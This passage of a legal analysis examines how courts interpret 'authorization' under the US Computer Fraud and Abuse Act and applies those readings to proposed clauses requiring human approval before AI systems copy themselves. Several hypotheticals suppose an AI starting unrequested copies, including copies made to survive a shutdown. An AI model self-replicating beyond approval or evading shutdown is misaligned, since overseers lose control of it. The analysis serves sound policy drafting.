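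Kerr argued that his proposal protects people who secure their data and lets everyone else use the internet without fear of terms they have not read. It also resembles the way criminal law treats consent in burglary and trespass, and it reduces the risk that a court will find the statute unconstitutionally vague. Kerr (2013) disclosed in testimony that he had worked on CFAA cases for the Justice Department and now defended people for free "to try to block the expansive readings of the Act". Sacharoff notes that many other scholars have argued for a code-based test. The Ninth Circuit came close to this test in a case about scraping LinkedIn profiles. According to Proskauer's summary, the court held that accessing data a network generally leaves open to the public is not "without authorization".

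The code-based reading does little about insiders, who can cause great damage without bypassing any technical barrier. For example, shortly before resigning, a Maryland system administrator named Briggs locked important files with passwords his employer did not know and put them in a directory named "ha-ha he-he". When the employer asked for the password, he said he had forgotten it. A Maryland court overturned his conviction for unauthorized access in 1998 because his job had required access to the computer. Kerr accepts that his proposal leaves such gaps and would fill them with other laws, including new ones to protect databases.

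It can also be hard to tell what counts as a barrier. Kerr gives the example of a website that asks for a password but accepts anything the visitor types, so the prompt looks like a barrier but keeps no one out. He thought most real cases would be clearer. Proskauer was less sure in 2021, when it asked whether blocking a visitor's internet address, or making visitors pass a test to show they are human, creates a barrier or merely states a policy.

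Under a code-based approval clause, a copy would be unapproved only if the AI system had bypassed a technical control, for example by stealing the credential needed to start new instances. Written instructions not to copy would have no legal effect. A developer could make any amount of copying lawful by leaving the controls off.

### Shared understandings of what is open

In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr (2016) asked why the law of physical trespass causes so much less trouble than computer trespass law, even though its statutes are no clearer. New York makes it an offence to enter premises "unlawfully", meaning without a licence or privilege to enter, but the legislature did not explain what gives a person either one. People manage because they share an understanding of which places are open, to whom and by what route. Customers may walk into a flower shop during business hours, but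 they may not climb through its window or enter a room marked for employees. In an Oregon case, an employee who had a key to his employer's home so that he could feed the pets committed trespass when he used it to enter for another reason.

The Supreme Court applied such an understanding to the front porch in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013). Any visitor may walk up to a house, knock and wait briefly for an answer. Police officers who brought a drug-sniffing dog to the door exceeded that customary invitation, even though they took the same path as any other visitor. Kerr argued that authorization to use a computer depends on similar norms. He had already traced the intended-function test in *Morris* to such a norm.

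Many of these norms do not exist yet. In *United States v. Auernheimer*, two men had used a program to collect more than 100,000 email addresses from an AT&T website, where the company had posted them at web addresses it assumed outsiders would not guess. Prosecutors compared the site to a house, which a stranger may not enter even if the door is open. The defence, which included Kerr, compared it to a public place. The two comparisons implied different norms, and nothing about the website showed which was right. The appeals court did not have to choose between them, because it reversed the conviction on the ground that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district.

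Kerr concluded that judges should choose the best rule on policy grounds and let norms develop around their decisions. He favors *authentication*, which means checking that a user is the person who has the right to the information. A web page that anyone can load would be open to all, even if the owner has hidden its address or blocked a particular visitor's connection, because he thinks such measures only slow people down. Once an owner requires a login, only the account holder and people acting on the account holder's behalf would have authorization. This rule is close to his 2003 proposal but more definite about which barriers count.

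If a judge chooses the rule because no norm exists, it is unclear how much the decision still depends on norms, and defendants learn at trial what understanding they were supposed to share. Kerr had earlier argued that courts should strike down vague access statutes or read them narrowly, and he wrote in 2016 that the argument retained "significant force".

Asking the public does not help much either. Kerr cites a survey by Matthew Kugler, who gave 593 American adults short descriptions of computer use and asked them to rate how authorized the user was, from one (not at all) to six (very much). An employee who sold the employer's trade secrets scored 1.43 on average, and the highest average, for an employee who checked the weather at work, was only 2.32. Yet 60% thought checking the weather deserved no punishment, and another 32% would have treated it like a parking offence. A jury asked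 only whether the use was authorized might therefore convict people whom hardly any jurors wanted to punish.

If approval depended on industry norms, extra copies made to handle rising customer traffic would count as approved, because providers routinely make them. Sending the weights to an unknown server would probably count as unapproved. Few other practices around AI agents are as settled, and developers could shift the norm by letting their systems copy themselves more freely. The IDAIS red line seems to exclude this reading, since it requires "explicit" approval.

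### Why one word supported four rules

Dictionaries could not settle which reading was right, because all four readings treat authorization as permission, as dictionaries do. Judges still cited them repeatedly, including Ikuta in rejecting the claim against Brekka and the judge in *Drew*. The readings differ over whether a technical barrier, a document, a relationship or a custom shows the limits of that permission. An owner often has several of these at once, and they can conflict. EF's web pages were open to everyone, but Gormley's contract restricted him. Citrin's laptop kept accepting his commands after he had turned against the company.

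Congress did not rank them, and Kerr calls its definition of exceeding authorized access circular.

This mattered less when legislators wrote the first computer crime laws. In 1975, a person who wanted to use a distant computer typically dialled in over a telephone line and typed a username and password. A stranger who guessed the password had got past a technical barrier, and he usually had no contract with the owner, no job there and no permission by custom. His access would have been unauthorized under all four readings. The readings began to give different results when the web let millions of strangers use other people's computers without a password, under terms that hardly anyone read.

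Many of the early decisions came from civil suits in which one business had treated another badly, and this also affected how courts read the statute. Kerr thinks judges will stretch an unclear statute further to make a competitor pay than to send someone to prison. He suspects that judges in these suits reasoned backwards from the harm, inferring that an owner who had suffered would not have wanted the access, and that the access was therefore unauthorized. Because the harms varied, judges who reasoned this way could base their rulings on whichever limit the defendant had crossed.

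## Van Buren: permission to enter, whatever the purpose

The Supreme Court took up the disagreement over use policies in *Van Buren v. United States*. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man named Albo for a loan, falsely claiming to need more than $15,000 for his son's medical bills. Albo recorded the conversation and took it to the sheriff's office. The FBI then set up a sting in which Albo offered Van Buren money to find out whether a certain woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran her licence plate through a state police database.

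Van Buren logged in with his own valid credentials, and looking up plates was part of his job. But his department allowed searches only for law enforcement and had trained him not to use the database for "an improper purpose", which included any personal use. Prosecutors charged him with exceeding authorized access under (a)(2). A jury convicted him, and the Eleventh Circuit, which had read the statute broadly since *Rodriguez*, upheld the conviction.

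On 3 June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that people exceed authorized access when they enter a computer with authorization and then obtain information from areas of it, "such as files, folders, or databases", that are off limits to them. The plate records were not off limits to Van Buren, so his corrupt reason for looking at them made no difference. The hospital clerk who opened her neighbour's medical file would also not have exceeded authorized access if her login opened the file and the only restriction was a staff handbook rule limiting her to work purposes.

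### The word "so"

Both sides agreed that Van Buren had entered the database with authorization. The dispute was over the rest of the definition in (e)(6), which covers information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

The government argued that "so", in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain", meant "in that particular manner or circumstance". On this reading, Van Buren was entitled to obtain plate records for police work but not for a bribe, and breaking any limit that an employer had clearly communicated could make a search a crime.

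Barrett read "so" more narrowly. Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that Barrett relied on a dictionary entry under which "so" refers to "the same manner as has been stated". By that point, the definition has stated only one manner of obtaining information, which is using a computer that one is authorized to access. The offence is therefore obtaining information that one is not entitled to obtain by using such a computer. Van Buren was entitled to obtain plate records by using the police computer, and his purpose was irrelevant because the definition does not mention purpose before "so". Barrett objected that the government's reading would cover "any circumstance-based limit appearing anywhere", even in a private agreement.

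The government argued that Barrett's reading made the word "so" superfluous. Barrett answered with the example of an employee who may read certain records in a filing cabinet down the hall but may not open the digital copies. Without "so", an employee who opened them anyway could argue that he was entitled to the information because he could have read it on paper. "So" rules out that defence, because he was not entitled to obtain the records *by computer*.

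This argument relies heavily on one small word, "so." Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, welcomed the result but called the discussion of the text tedious. The example does show that Barrett's reading gives the word some effect, though it is hard to believe that Congress was much worried about people entitled only to the paper copy.

### A gate that is up or down

Barrett's argument from the structure of the statute is easier to apply to other rules. She read "without authorization" in (a)(2) as protecting computers against outside hackers, and "exceeds authorized access" as protecting the information inside them against people who had entered properly. In her view, both call for "a gates-up-or-down inquiry": a person either can (gate up) or cannot (gate down) access a system, and the same is true of any given area within it.

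The government's reading treated the two phrases differently. Purpose mattered when someone obtained information, but the government did not argue that an employee who logs in for a bad reason is on the computer "without authorization". Barrett noted that the government had not explained why Congress would forbid looking at information for an improper purpose but allow entering the computer for one.

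She found further support in the provisions on civil suits, whose definitions of "damage" and "loss" focus, she wrote, on "technological harms" such as corrupted files. That focus suits a law against hacking better than a law against employees who misuse information they may see. An earlier version of the statute had also referred to the "purposes" to which a person's authorization did not extend. Congress later removed that reference, which makes it unlikely that the word "so" still limits access by purpose.

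### The dissent's argument from property

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. He thought "entitled" mattered more than "so". The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) summarises his argument: people are entitled to do something only if they have a right to do it, which depends on the circumstances. An officer has a right to search plate records when he has proper grounds, such as an investigation. Van Buren had none, so he was not entitled to the record at all.

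Property law often works this way. Someone allowed to enter land for one purpose can be a trespasser if he enters for another, and Thomas saw no reason to treat computers differently. The Oregon employee had a key so that he could feed his employer's pets. When he used it for another purpose, the gate was up, in Barrett's terms, but he still trespassed. People who lend things think the same way. A woman who lends her neighbour a car for a trip to the hospital has not agreed to let him take it on holiday.

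The dissent also fits the reason employers grant access. A police department opens its database to officers because they need it for their work, and a bank does the same for the staff who look for fraud. At oral argument Alito asked what would protect the public under a narrow reading if such a bank employee misused that access. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who may obtain business records for billing, and who does not violate the CFAA by obtaining them to sell to a competitor or a foreign government. Laws on trade secrets, medical privacy, espionage and wire fraud cover some of these cases but not all, and the employer can fire the culprit, as Van Buren's did.

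Thomas probably had the better account of how people use the word "entitled", but his comparison with land is weaker than it looks. People usually know why a homeowner has given them a key, because they share an understanding of what such favours are for. An employer sets the permitted purposes of a work computer in documents that it can change at any time and may not enforce. This difference matters more because the CFAA applies to nearly every computer with an internet connection, not only to police databases and banks.

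### Everyday use and employers' wording

Barrett's last argument was about ordinary computer users, whom Kerr had already worried about in 2003. She wrote that the government's reading would attach criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Her examples included sending a personal email from a work computer reserved for business, and violating a website's terms by embellishing a dating profile or using a pseudonym on Facebook.

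Liability would also depend on how an employer worded its policy, as it did in 1987 for Laurence Olson, a police officer. Van Buren could go to prison if the policy barred *accessing* the database for private purposes, but might not if it barred only *using* its information for private purposes. Barrett did not want liability to rest on "a fine distinction controlled by the drafting practices of private parties".

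Van Buren's supporters could also appeal to the rule of lenity, as Ikuta had in *Brekka*. The rule gives people fair warning of what is a crime and leaves the creation of crimes to legislators. But a court needs it only if the text is still unclear after the usual methods of interpretation. Barrett thought the text and structure had already settled the matter, so she treated the consequences for ordinary users as extra support. This makes the decision firmer in one respect, because it doesn't rest on resolving an ambiguity in the defendant's favor, but it also makes the decision depend closely on the wording of one statute.

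### What footnote 8 left open

The Court did not decide what counts as a gate. In footnote 8, Barrett wrote that the Court "need not address" whether the inquiry depends only on technological limits or also on "limits contained in contracts or policies". The Court therefore rejected limits based on a user's purpose but did not decide whether a written rule could close off part of a computer.

The Congressional Research Service described several ways to read the footnote. Under one reading, a written rule can put an area of a computer off limits, even though it cannot limit the purposes for which people use the rest. An employee who plays solitaire against a rule reserving the computer for business would commit no offence. The same employee might commit one if the rule instead prohibited opening the "games" folder, even if the folder had no password. This reading fits the footnote's wording,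 but it brings back the problem Barrett had just complained about, since an employer could create a crime by rephrasing a policy.

The test might also be mostly technical, with written rules helping to show what a barrier means. A password would carry little legal weight if the company that set it gave it out and told people they could share it. The Court may also have meant the footnote to preserve earlier decisions that let an owner withdraw permission by letter. Shortly after *Van Buren*, it sent *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a dispute about such a letter, back to the Ninth Circuit for reconsideration.

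Commentators disagreed about how much the Court had settled. Kerr, who had urged it to adopt a code-based test, said in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that the decision "doesn't answer everything" but "answers a lot". Zhao (2023), in *Gates of Computer Trespass*, argued that the test was unsuitable because the Court had not defined the gates, and proposed that both barriers in code and checks on a user's identity should count as gates. McCarthy (2022), in *The CFAA “Gates-Up-or-Down” Metaphor Is Baffling Courts*, compared reading the opinion to reading *Finnegans Wake*, which a friend's book club gave up on after three months on six pages.

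Ohm was more hopeful. He predicted that judges would rarely, if ever, find a gate in terms of service or an employment policy alone, because people can see whether a gate is open but cannot know the terms of a document they have not read. He still wanted the law to recognise barriers other than code. A clear, well-founded letter gives a person notice to stay out, as a password does, and he saw nothing in the statute that honours "ten hours of coding effort but not ten hours of legal work".

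His argument is persuasive if the point of a gate is to give notice, but less so if the point is to confine the crime to something like hacking, because even a clearly written letter is a poor substitute for a password. *Van Buren* contains support for both views, which is probably why lower courts have found it hard to apply.

### Restraint by prosecutors

In May 2022 the Justice Department limited the CFAA cases its prosecutors may bring. The policy, *9-48.000* in the department's manual for federal prosecutors, allows a charge of exceeding authorized access only if the computer is divided into areas "in a computational sense", meaning by code or configuration rather than by contracts or employee policies. The defendant must have entered an area that was unconditionally closed to him, and must have known the facts that made his access unauthorized.

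The Department of Justice's announcement listed conduct that would not be enough for charges, including checking sports scores or paying bills at work and inventing details for a dating profile. For the first time, the department also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, in which people test systems for flaws so that someone can fix them. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If that section objects to a charge of exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office.

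The policy is not quite consistent on footnote 8. Its list of conditions requires that code make the division, but the comment below the list makes a "narrow exception" for contracts and policies that entirely prohibit a person from opening particular files or accounts. The comment does rule out prosecuting people solely for breaking an access restriction in the terms of a website open to the general public.

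This restraint helps ordinary users, but it protects them less than a narrow statute would. The department wrote that the policy creates no rights that a defendant could enforce. It took effect immediately, replacing a 2014 policy, and a later administration could replace it just as quickly. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, pointed out that the policy does not bind private companies, so they may still sue a researcher whom no prosecutor would charge. Legislators who write a broad approval clause and count on enforcers to apply it sensibly would be relying on similarly weak protection.

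### A borrowed password

The most important later decision on use policies is the Third Circuit's *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025). In January 2021 Nicole Durenleau, a compliance manager at the debt-collection firm NRA, was at home with COVID and had no work laptop. A letter on her desk required the firm to pay a $250 fine to a Wyoming agency that day or risk losing the chance to renew a licence without a hearing. The chief executive emailed her that how she fixed it "is your problem".

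Durenleau could not remember her password for the licensing system, so she phoned a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, and shared the login for her work computer. Badaczewski logged in from the office as Durenleau and opened a spreadsheet, "My Passwords.xlsx", which held passwords for dozens of systems. She sent Durenleau the one she needed. The next day Badaczewski logged in again and emailed the whole spreadsheet to Durenleau's private Gmail account, apparently by mistake. NRA's policies forbade employees to share passwords for any reason or to store them in readable form. After Durenleau resigned and her lawyer wrote to the firm about sexual harassment there, NRA sued both women under the CFAA and other laws.

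Judge Thomas Ambro's opinion, reproduced in NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025), addressed, at least for employees, the question footnote 8 had left open. Both women worked for NRA, which had given them access to its systems. He wrote that in *Van Buren*'s terms "the gates were up", even if the firm's policies were road signs telling the women to stop and turn around. He held that without evidence of "code-based hacking", an employer cannot use the CFAA to sue current employees for breaking its computer-use policies. It can still sue them for breach of contract or under other state laws.

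Ambro relied on lenity more than Barrett had. Like Ikuta, he considered what a ruling in a civil suit would mean for criminal defendants, and he added that private policies are often long, opaque and seldom read.

NRA had a better argument than Ambro's tone suggests. Its staff could enter the network only from the office or through a company laptop with extra authentication, so technical barriers kept Durenleau out while she was ill. Badaczewski got into Durenleau's account with Durenleau's password, and Kerr's original code-based proposal treated posing as another user as one of the main ways to bypass a barrier. NRA also pointed out that *Nosal I* and *WEC Carolina*, both narrow decisions, had described an employee who uses a colleague's login as obtaining information in an unauthorized manner. Ambro avoided the difficulty by asking whether each woman had access to NRA's systems as a whole.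 That makes the ruling narrower than some versions of the code-based reading, and it is hard to reconcile with Barrett's attention to separate areas within a system.

He also wrote that even if Badaczewski had lacked authorization, she had not *intentionally* exceeded it, because she believed she was doing what her supervisors wanted. NRA objected that *Van Buren* had made motives irrelevant. But a motive is different from a belief about permission. Van Buren knew that his department forbade the search, whereas Badaczewski thought that her colleague's request and the deadline made her actions acceptable.

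In October 2025, the Third Circuit panel replaced its August opinion with an amended version but kept the result (*NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau*, 2025). Justice Alito denied NRA a stay in January 2026 (Supreme Court docket, *NRA Group, LLC, Applicant v. Nicole Durenleau, et al*, 2026), and on 30 March the Court declined to hear the case (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Debt Firm’s Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers*, 2026). The Court did not endorse the ruling by declining the case, so the question in footnote 8 remains open outside the Third Circuit.

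| Limit on a current employee | *Van Buren* | 2022 charging policy | *Durenleau* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy allows searches only for work | No violation | No charge | No violation |
| A policy bars a folder that the employee's login opens | Left open | Conditions rule out a charge, but the comment may allow one | No violation |
| The login does not open the folder, and the employee exploits a flaw to get in | Violation | Charge possible | Violation |

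### Later decisions

Two months after the amended *Durenleau* opinion, Ambro wrote for the court again in the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* (2025). After resigning from a charity, a woman had kept reading a board member's email through a link that the charity had not yet disabled. The court threw out her accomplice's conviction because the charity had done nothing to withdraw permission. But Ambro limited the ruling to cases without a contract "linking authorization with employment". This left room for a written agreement to end authorization when an employee leaves, although he had just refused to let written policies end it for current employees.

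The Tenth Circuit's *Moxie Pest Control (Utah), LLC v. Kyle Nielsen* (2026) involved access by outsiders. Nielsen, the sales president of a pest-control company called Aptive, paid a man $2,000 to join its rival Moxie and hand over his login, which Nielsen then used to copy Moxie's sales records. The judges contrasted Nielsen with Van Buren, who had used his own credentials. They had no doubt that Nielsen's access was unauthorized, and Aptive did not dispute the point at that stage.

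In both *Moxie* and *Durenleau*, the account holder willingly shared the password. The clearest difference is that Badaczewski worked for the company that owned the system, while Nielsen worked for a competitor. So the company's decision to admit a person seems to matter more than the account holder's consent or the password.

Aptive did dispute whether Moxie had suffered a "loss", since nothing had happened to Moxie's files. Some trial judges had taken Barrett's remark about technological harms to mean that the cost of investigating a break-in does not count by itself. The Tenth Circuit disagreed and let Moxie count what it had spent identifying the intruder and his methods. McCarthy, in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, objected that any company with a lawyer and an incident-response firm can reach the $5,000 threshold "by lunchtime". If he is right, the threshold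 will do little to stop companies suing over access that merely annoys them.

The Ninth Circuit ruled on an AI agent's access to Amazon's website in August 2026. But Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the decision depended on who had accessed the site, a separate question from purpose.

### Copies made for another purpose

Suppose an operator allows an AI system to start copies of itself on a group of servers so that it can answer customers at busy times. One night, when demand is low, the system starts ten copies on the same servers to run an experiment that nobody requested. If a court treats approval as a gate, the ten copies are lawful, because a human approved copying on those servers and the system's purpose does not matter. The same would be true if the system made the copies to survive a shutdown, which is the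 kind of copying that most worries supporters of these rules.

This prediction is an inference, since no court has interpreted an approval clause, and parts of Barrett's reasoning would not carry over. Her argument about "so" depends on a definition that the replication proposals do not contain. The IDAIS red line requires "explicit" approval, and a judge could reasonably find that explicit approval of copies for customers does not cover copies for an experiment. Her argument about everyday conduct is also weaker here, because a rule on AI systems that copy themselves would make few office workers criminals. Lenity would still favour the defendant if the rule were criminal and the scope of the approval were unclear.

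The CFAA also contains a competing model, the act-by-act test that the Fifth Circuit applied to Michael Thomas, the IT manager who sabotaged his employer's network. If drafters don't specify which test applies, a court might follow that decision instead of *Van Buren*.

They could avoid the guess by making purpose part of the approval, such as by forbidding any copy "except for a purpose that a human has approved". Somebody would then have to prove why the system made each copy. Van Buren's purpose was easy to show because the FBI had arranged the bribe. An AI system's purpose may be much harder to establish, particularly if the same copies also answered customers.

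Limits on the number of copies, the servers they may use and how long approval lasts would be easier to check. But whether an operator builds those limits into software or only states them in instructions could matter as much as what the limits are. Under reasoning like Ambro's, a software quota that blocks an eleventh copy would be a gate, while an instruction to stop at ten would be only a road sign.

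## Whose permission counts, and how it ends

*Van Buren*'s "gates-up-or-down" test asks whether a person has permission to access a computer or a particular part of it. The CFAA leaves open who can grant or revoke that permission, how it ends, and whether anyone needs it to read a public web page. The most influential answers come from the Ninth Circuit and a trial court in California.

### A colleague's password

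David Nosal was a regional director at Korn/Ferry, a firm that finds executives for other companies. In 2004, after it passed him over for a promotion, he decided to leave, but he agreed to stay on for a year as a contractor and not to compete. He then secretly set up a rival firm with some colleagues. Korn/Ferry cancelled his login that December, and cancelled Becky Christian's and Mark Jacobson's when they left to join him.

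The new firm lacked Searcher, Korn/Ferry's database of more than a million executives. Nosal's former assistant, Jacqueline Froehlich-L'Heureaux, had stayed at Korn/Ferry at his request. Three times in 2005, Christian or Jacobson borrowed her username and password and searched the database.

*Nosal I* had cleared Nosal of charges over data that his colleagues took with their own logins while they still worked at Korn/Ferry. A jury convicted him over the borrowed login, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction two to one in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), usually called *Nosal II*. Judge McKeown wrote for the majority that only Korn/Ferry could decide who used its computers, so an employee could not readmit people the company had shut out. A clear withdrawal of access, she wrote, "closes both the front door and the back door".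 Otherwise, she argued, any employee could give passwords to competitors or bank robbers, and the CFAA would not cover a hacker with a helper on the inside.

Judge Reinhardt dissented because he thought that dictionary definitions of "authorization" did not address the dispute, which was about who could give it. Both the owner of a computer and the holder of an account on it have a plausible claim to that power, and he would have accepted permission from either. He wrote that nobody would convict a man of breaking and entering if a houseguest had invited him in, even over the homeowner's objection. He also pointed out that Christian could lawfully have talked Froehlich-L'Heureaux through the same searches over the phone.

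Reinhardt worried most about criminalising ordinary password sharing, such as a husband giving his wife his bank password to pay a bill when the bank allows only the customer to log in. McKeown replied that Nosal's offence required an intent to defraud, which the couple would not have. This answer is weak because "without authorization" also appears in subsection (a)(2), which has no fraud requirement. Her better point was that Korn/Ferry had revoked these people's access and they knew it. She did not decide how the law applies to cases with "a less stark revocation".

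In *Password-sharing case divides Ninth Circuit in Nosal II*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr called the result right on its facts but the majority's analysis less helpful than it could have been. Under his rule, use of a borrowed login is authorized only while the borrower acts for the account holder. That would cover a wife paying her husband's bill but not Christian and Jacobson, who were collecting names for their own business.

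### When users agree and the platform refuses

A week after the first version of *Nosal II*, three other Ninth Circuit judges decided a case where the account holders were customers rather than employees. Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends. Users who clicked a button marked "Yes, I do!" allowed Power to post the offer through their Facebook accounts.

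Facebook found out on 1 December and sent Power a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It also blocked Power's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. Power switched to other addresses and continued until late January. The campaign produced more than 60,000 emails through Facebook's system and an unknown number of internal messages.

The Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Power Ventures*, held that Power violated the CFAA only after it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Until then, Judge Graber wrote, Power could reasonably have taken the users' consent as permission to use Facebook's computers. She compared Power's position after the letter to that of a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and takes a shotgun to the bank, which throws him out and bans him. He cannot go back in with only his friend's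 permission, because he needs the bank's as well.

The analogy is stricter than the ruling. If Power had needed Facebook's agreement from the beginning, it would have broken the law with the first click, since Facebook had never agreed to the campaign. Graber applied something closer to a veto, under which an account holder can let someone in until the owner objects.

A clause that requires only "human" approval could lead to the same dispute. Suppose a customer tells an AI system to copy itself onto the customer's servers, and the developer's rules forbid it. If any human with a plausible claim can approve, as Reinhardt would have allowed for access, the copy is lawful. Under a veto like Facebook's, it is lawful until the developer objects. If the developer has the exclusive control that Korn/Ferry had, the customer's approval has no effect.

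The 2016 majorities could treat the computer's owner as the person whose permission counted. With AI copying, the developer may own the weights, a cloud provider may own the machines, and a customer may hold the account billed for them, so "the owner" would not identify one person. Prosecutors have not solved this problem for access either. The Department of Justice's 2022 *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy rules out charges of access without authorization if anyone "with the authority to grant such authorization" gave it, but applying that rule requires already knowing who has the authority. The British statute comes closer to an answer by referring to the person entitled to control access.

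### What ends a permission

Graber drew two rules from earlier cases. The first is that an owner can end permission by explicitly withdrawing it, after which neither technical tricks nor a third party's help excuses further access. The second is that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

A letter can end permission where a contract cannot, because it gives notice. Unlike terms of use, Facebook's letter was addressed to Power specifically, with an instruction to stop and a warning that it might have broken federal and state law. Facebook also complained in the letter that Power had violated its terms, but Graber did not treat that as decisive, because Power had no direct relationship with Facebook and, as far as she could tell, was not bound by any terms.

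Power's executives left unusually good evidence that the company understood the letter. Three days after the letter arrived, one executive conceded in an email that Power might have interfered with Facebook's computers "without authorization". The chief executive wrote that a block by Facebook could become a "national battle" that would get Power "huge attention".

More surprisingly, Graber gave the technical barrier less weight than the letter. Getting around an IP block would not be enough by itself, she wrote, because a blocked user receives no message and might never notice the block, or might assume that a roommate on the same connection had caused it. The block only helped confirm what the letter had already made clear. This fits badly with a purely code-based reading, and it supports Ohm's later argument that a clear letter can give notice as well as a password can.

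Three years earlier, in *Craigslist Inc. v. 3taps Inc* (2013), a trial judge in the Northern District of California had put more weight on blocking. Craigslist runs a website of classified ads that anyone can read. 3Taps copied all of the ads in real time and republished them, including on one of its own sites that essentially duplicated Craigslist. Craigslist told 3Taps by letter that it could no longer visit the site "for any reason" and blocked its IP addresses. 3Taps kept copying through other addresses and through proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from.

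Judge Charles Breyer accepted that Craigslist had authorized everyone to read its advertisements, but held that it could withdraw that permission from one visitor, as a shopkeeper can ban a disruptive customer. The usual worry about obscure policies did not arise, because a banned visitor has "only one, clear rule" to follow, which is to stay away. 3Taps objected that Craigslist was really punishing it for how it used the advertisements. Breyer agreed that this was the motive but thought it irrelevant because the ban was total. He added that a supposed ban in a site's terms might actually be a restriction on use.

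The judge was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, and he took Craigslist's allegations as true. He relied on the letter and the block together and declined to say what else might effectively withdraw permission.

| What the owner did | Did it end permission? |
|---|---|
| Published terms of use, which the visitor broke | No, if there was nothing more (*Power Ventures*) |
| Wrote terms under which any breach ends permission automatically | Left open (*Power Ventures*) |
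| Blocked an IP address without explanation | No (*Power Ventures*) |
| Let an employee's password expire | Not necessarily (*Nosal II*) |
| Cancelled the logins of people who had left | Yes, even if a current employee lent them hers (*Nosal II*) |
| Sent a personal letter and blocked the visitor's address | Yes (*Power Ventures*; *3Taps*, on the facts alleged) |

The Department of Justice does not let its prosecutors charge people with exceeding authorized access on the theory that a contract automatically withdrew their permission once they did something it prohibited. But prosecutors may treat permission as over once the defendants "receive and understand" an unambiguous written demand to stop.

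Withdrawing permission works fairly well for access because visitors have to keep coming back, and each visit after the letter is a new act. Facebook's award, which a later update to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016) put at almost $80,000, covered only the period after the letter.

Copying differs from access because the act is over once the copy exists. Suppose an operator approves twenty copies on Monday, the system makes them, and the operator withdraws its approval on Wednesday. A twenty-first copy made on Thursday would be unapproved. But a clause that forbids only replicating without approval would not cover the twenty already running, because each was lawful when the system made it. The access cases do not help here, because the courts did not have to decide what happens to something a visitor lawfully made before the owner objected. To make withdrawal apply to those copies,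 a drafter would have to regulate running them as well as making them.

How to give notice that approval has been withdrawn also needs thought. Korn/Ferry, Facebook and Craigslist dealt with people and companies that could read a letter or notice a cancelled login. An operator who withdraws approval by instructing one of twenty copies may not have reached the other nineteen, and none of these cases shows whether telling a program something counts as notice to anyone. Approval that lapses automatically, for instance when a system moves to another provider's servers, would avoid the need for a message and would resemble the automatic withdrawal that *Power Ventures* left open.

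### Pages with no gate

Breyer treated a public website as one that everyone has permission to enter. The Ninth Circuit later suggested that entering such a site requires no permission, so the owner has none to withdraw.

LinkedIn lets its members make their profiles visible to anyone with a web browser. hiQ Labs, a small company, copied those profiles and sold employers analyses of their workers' skills and of who might be about to quit. In 2017, within a month of announcing plans for a somewhat similar product, LinkedIn warned hiQ by letter that any further copying would violate the CFAA, and mentioned technical measures to block it. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts while a case continues.

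A letter combined with blocking had been enough in *3Taps*. But the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) when it reconsidered the case after *Van Buren*. The judges thought the word "authorization" implies a place where people ordinarily need permission. In their view, if anyone may enter, refusing one visitor is "a ban" and does not make that visitor's access unauthorized. A public web page has "no gates to lift or lower in the first place", so *Van Buren*'s test applies only to computers that require permission.

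The judges found support in the statute's history. A 1984 House report had compared the offence to "breaking and entering", and the few computers that Congress protected that year, such as those holding national security or financial data, were all closed to the public. *Nosal II* and *Power Ventures* were consistent with their reading, because the Searcher database in the first case and the Facebook accounts in the second both required a password.

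Breyer had a reasonable argument for the opposite view. Congress limited a neighbouring offence, (a)(3), to "nonpublic" government computers but left that word out of (a)(2), which suggests that (a)(2) covers public ones too. The Ninth Circuit answered that Congress had added "nonpublic" only to make clear that people allowed to use an agency's public website could still be guilty of breaking into its other computers. The wording alone probably favours Breyer, but his reading lets a company turn one reader into a potential criminal for viewing a page that everyone else may view. The Ninth Circuit also feared "information monopolies" if companies such as LinkedIn could decide, on any basis, who may collect data that the companies have made public but do not own.

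*hiQ* was a preliminary ruling. To keep its injunction, hiQ needed only to raise "serious questions" about the CFAA, because it faced going out of business while LinkedIn risked much less. The judges wrote that reading public data is "likely" not access without authorization. They added that owners might still sue over copying under other laws, including those on copyright, breach of contract and interference with property.

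The word "explicit" in the IDAIS red line and the Global Call's example reverses this default. A system that found it could start new copies on a group of servers without an approval step could not treat the lack of one as permission.

In Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the trigger for a system that gains access to its own weights without "authorization" has no such word. If a company had published those weights for anyone to download, a judge who followed *hiQ* might conclude that the authorization test does not apply. That is an inference from a case about web pages, and a judge might decide otherwise because of the bill's purpose.

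### A presumption for AI agents

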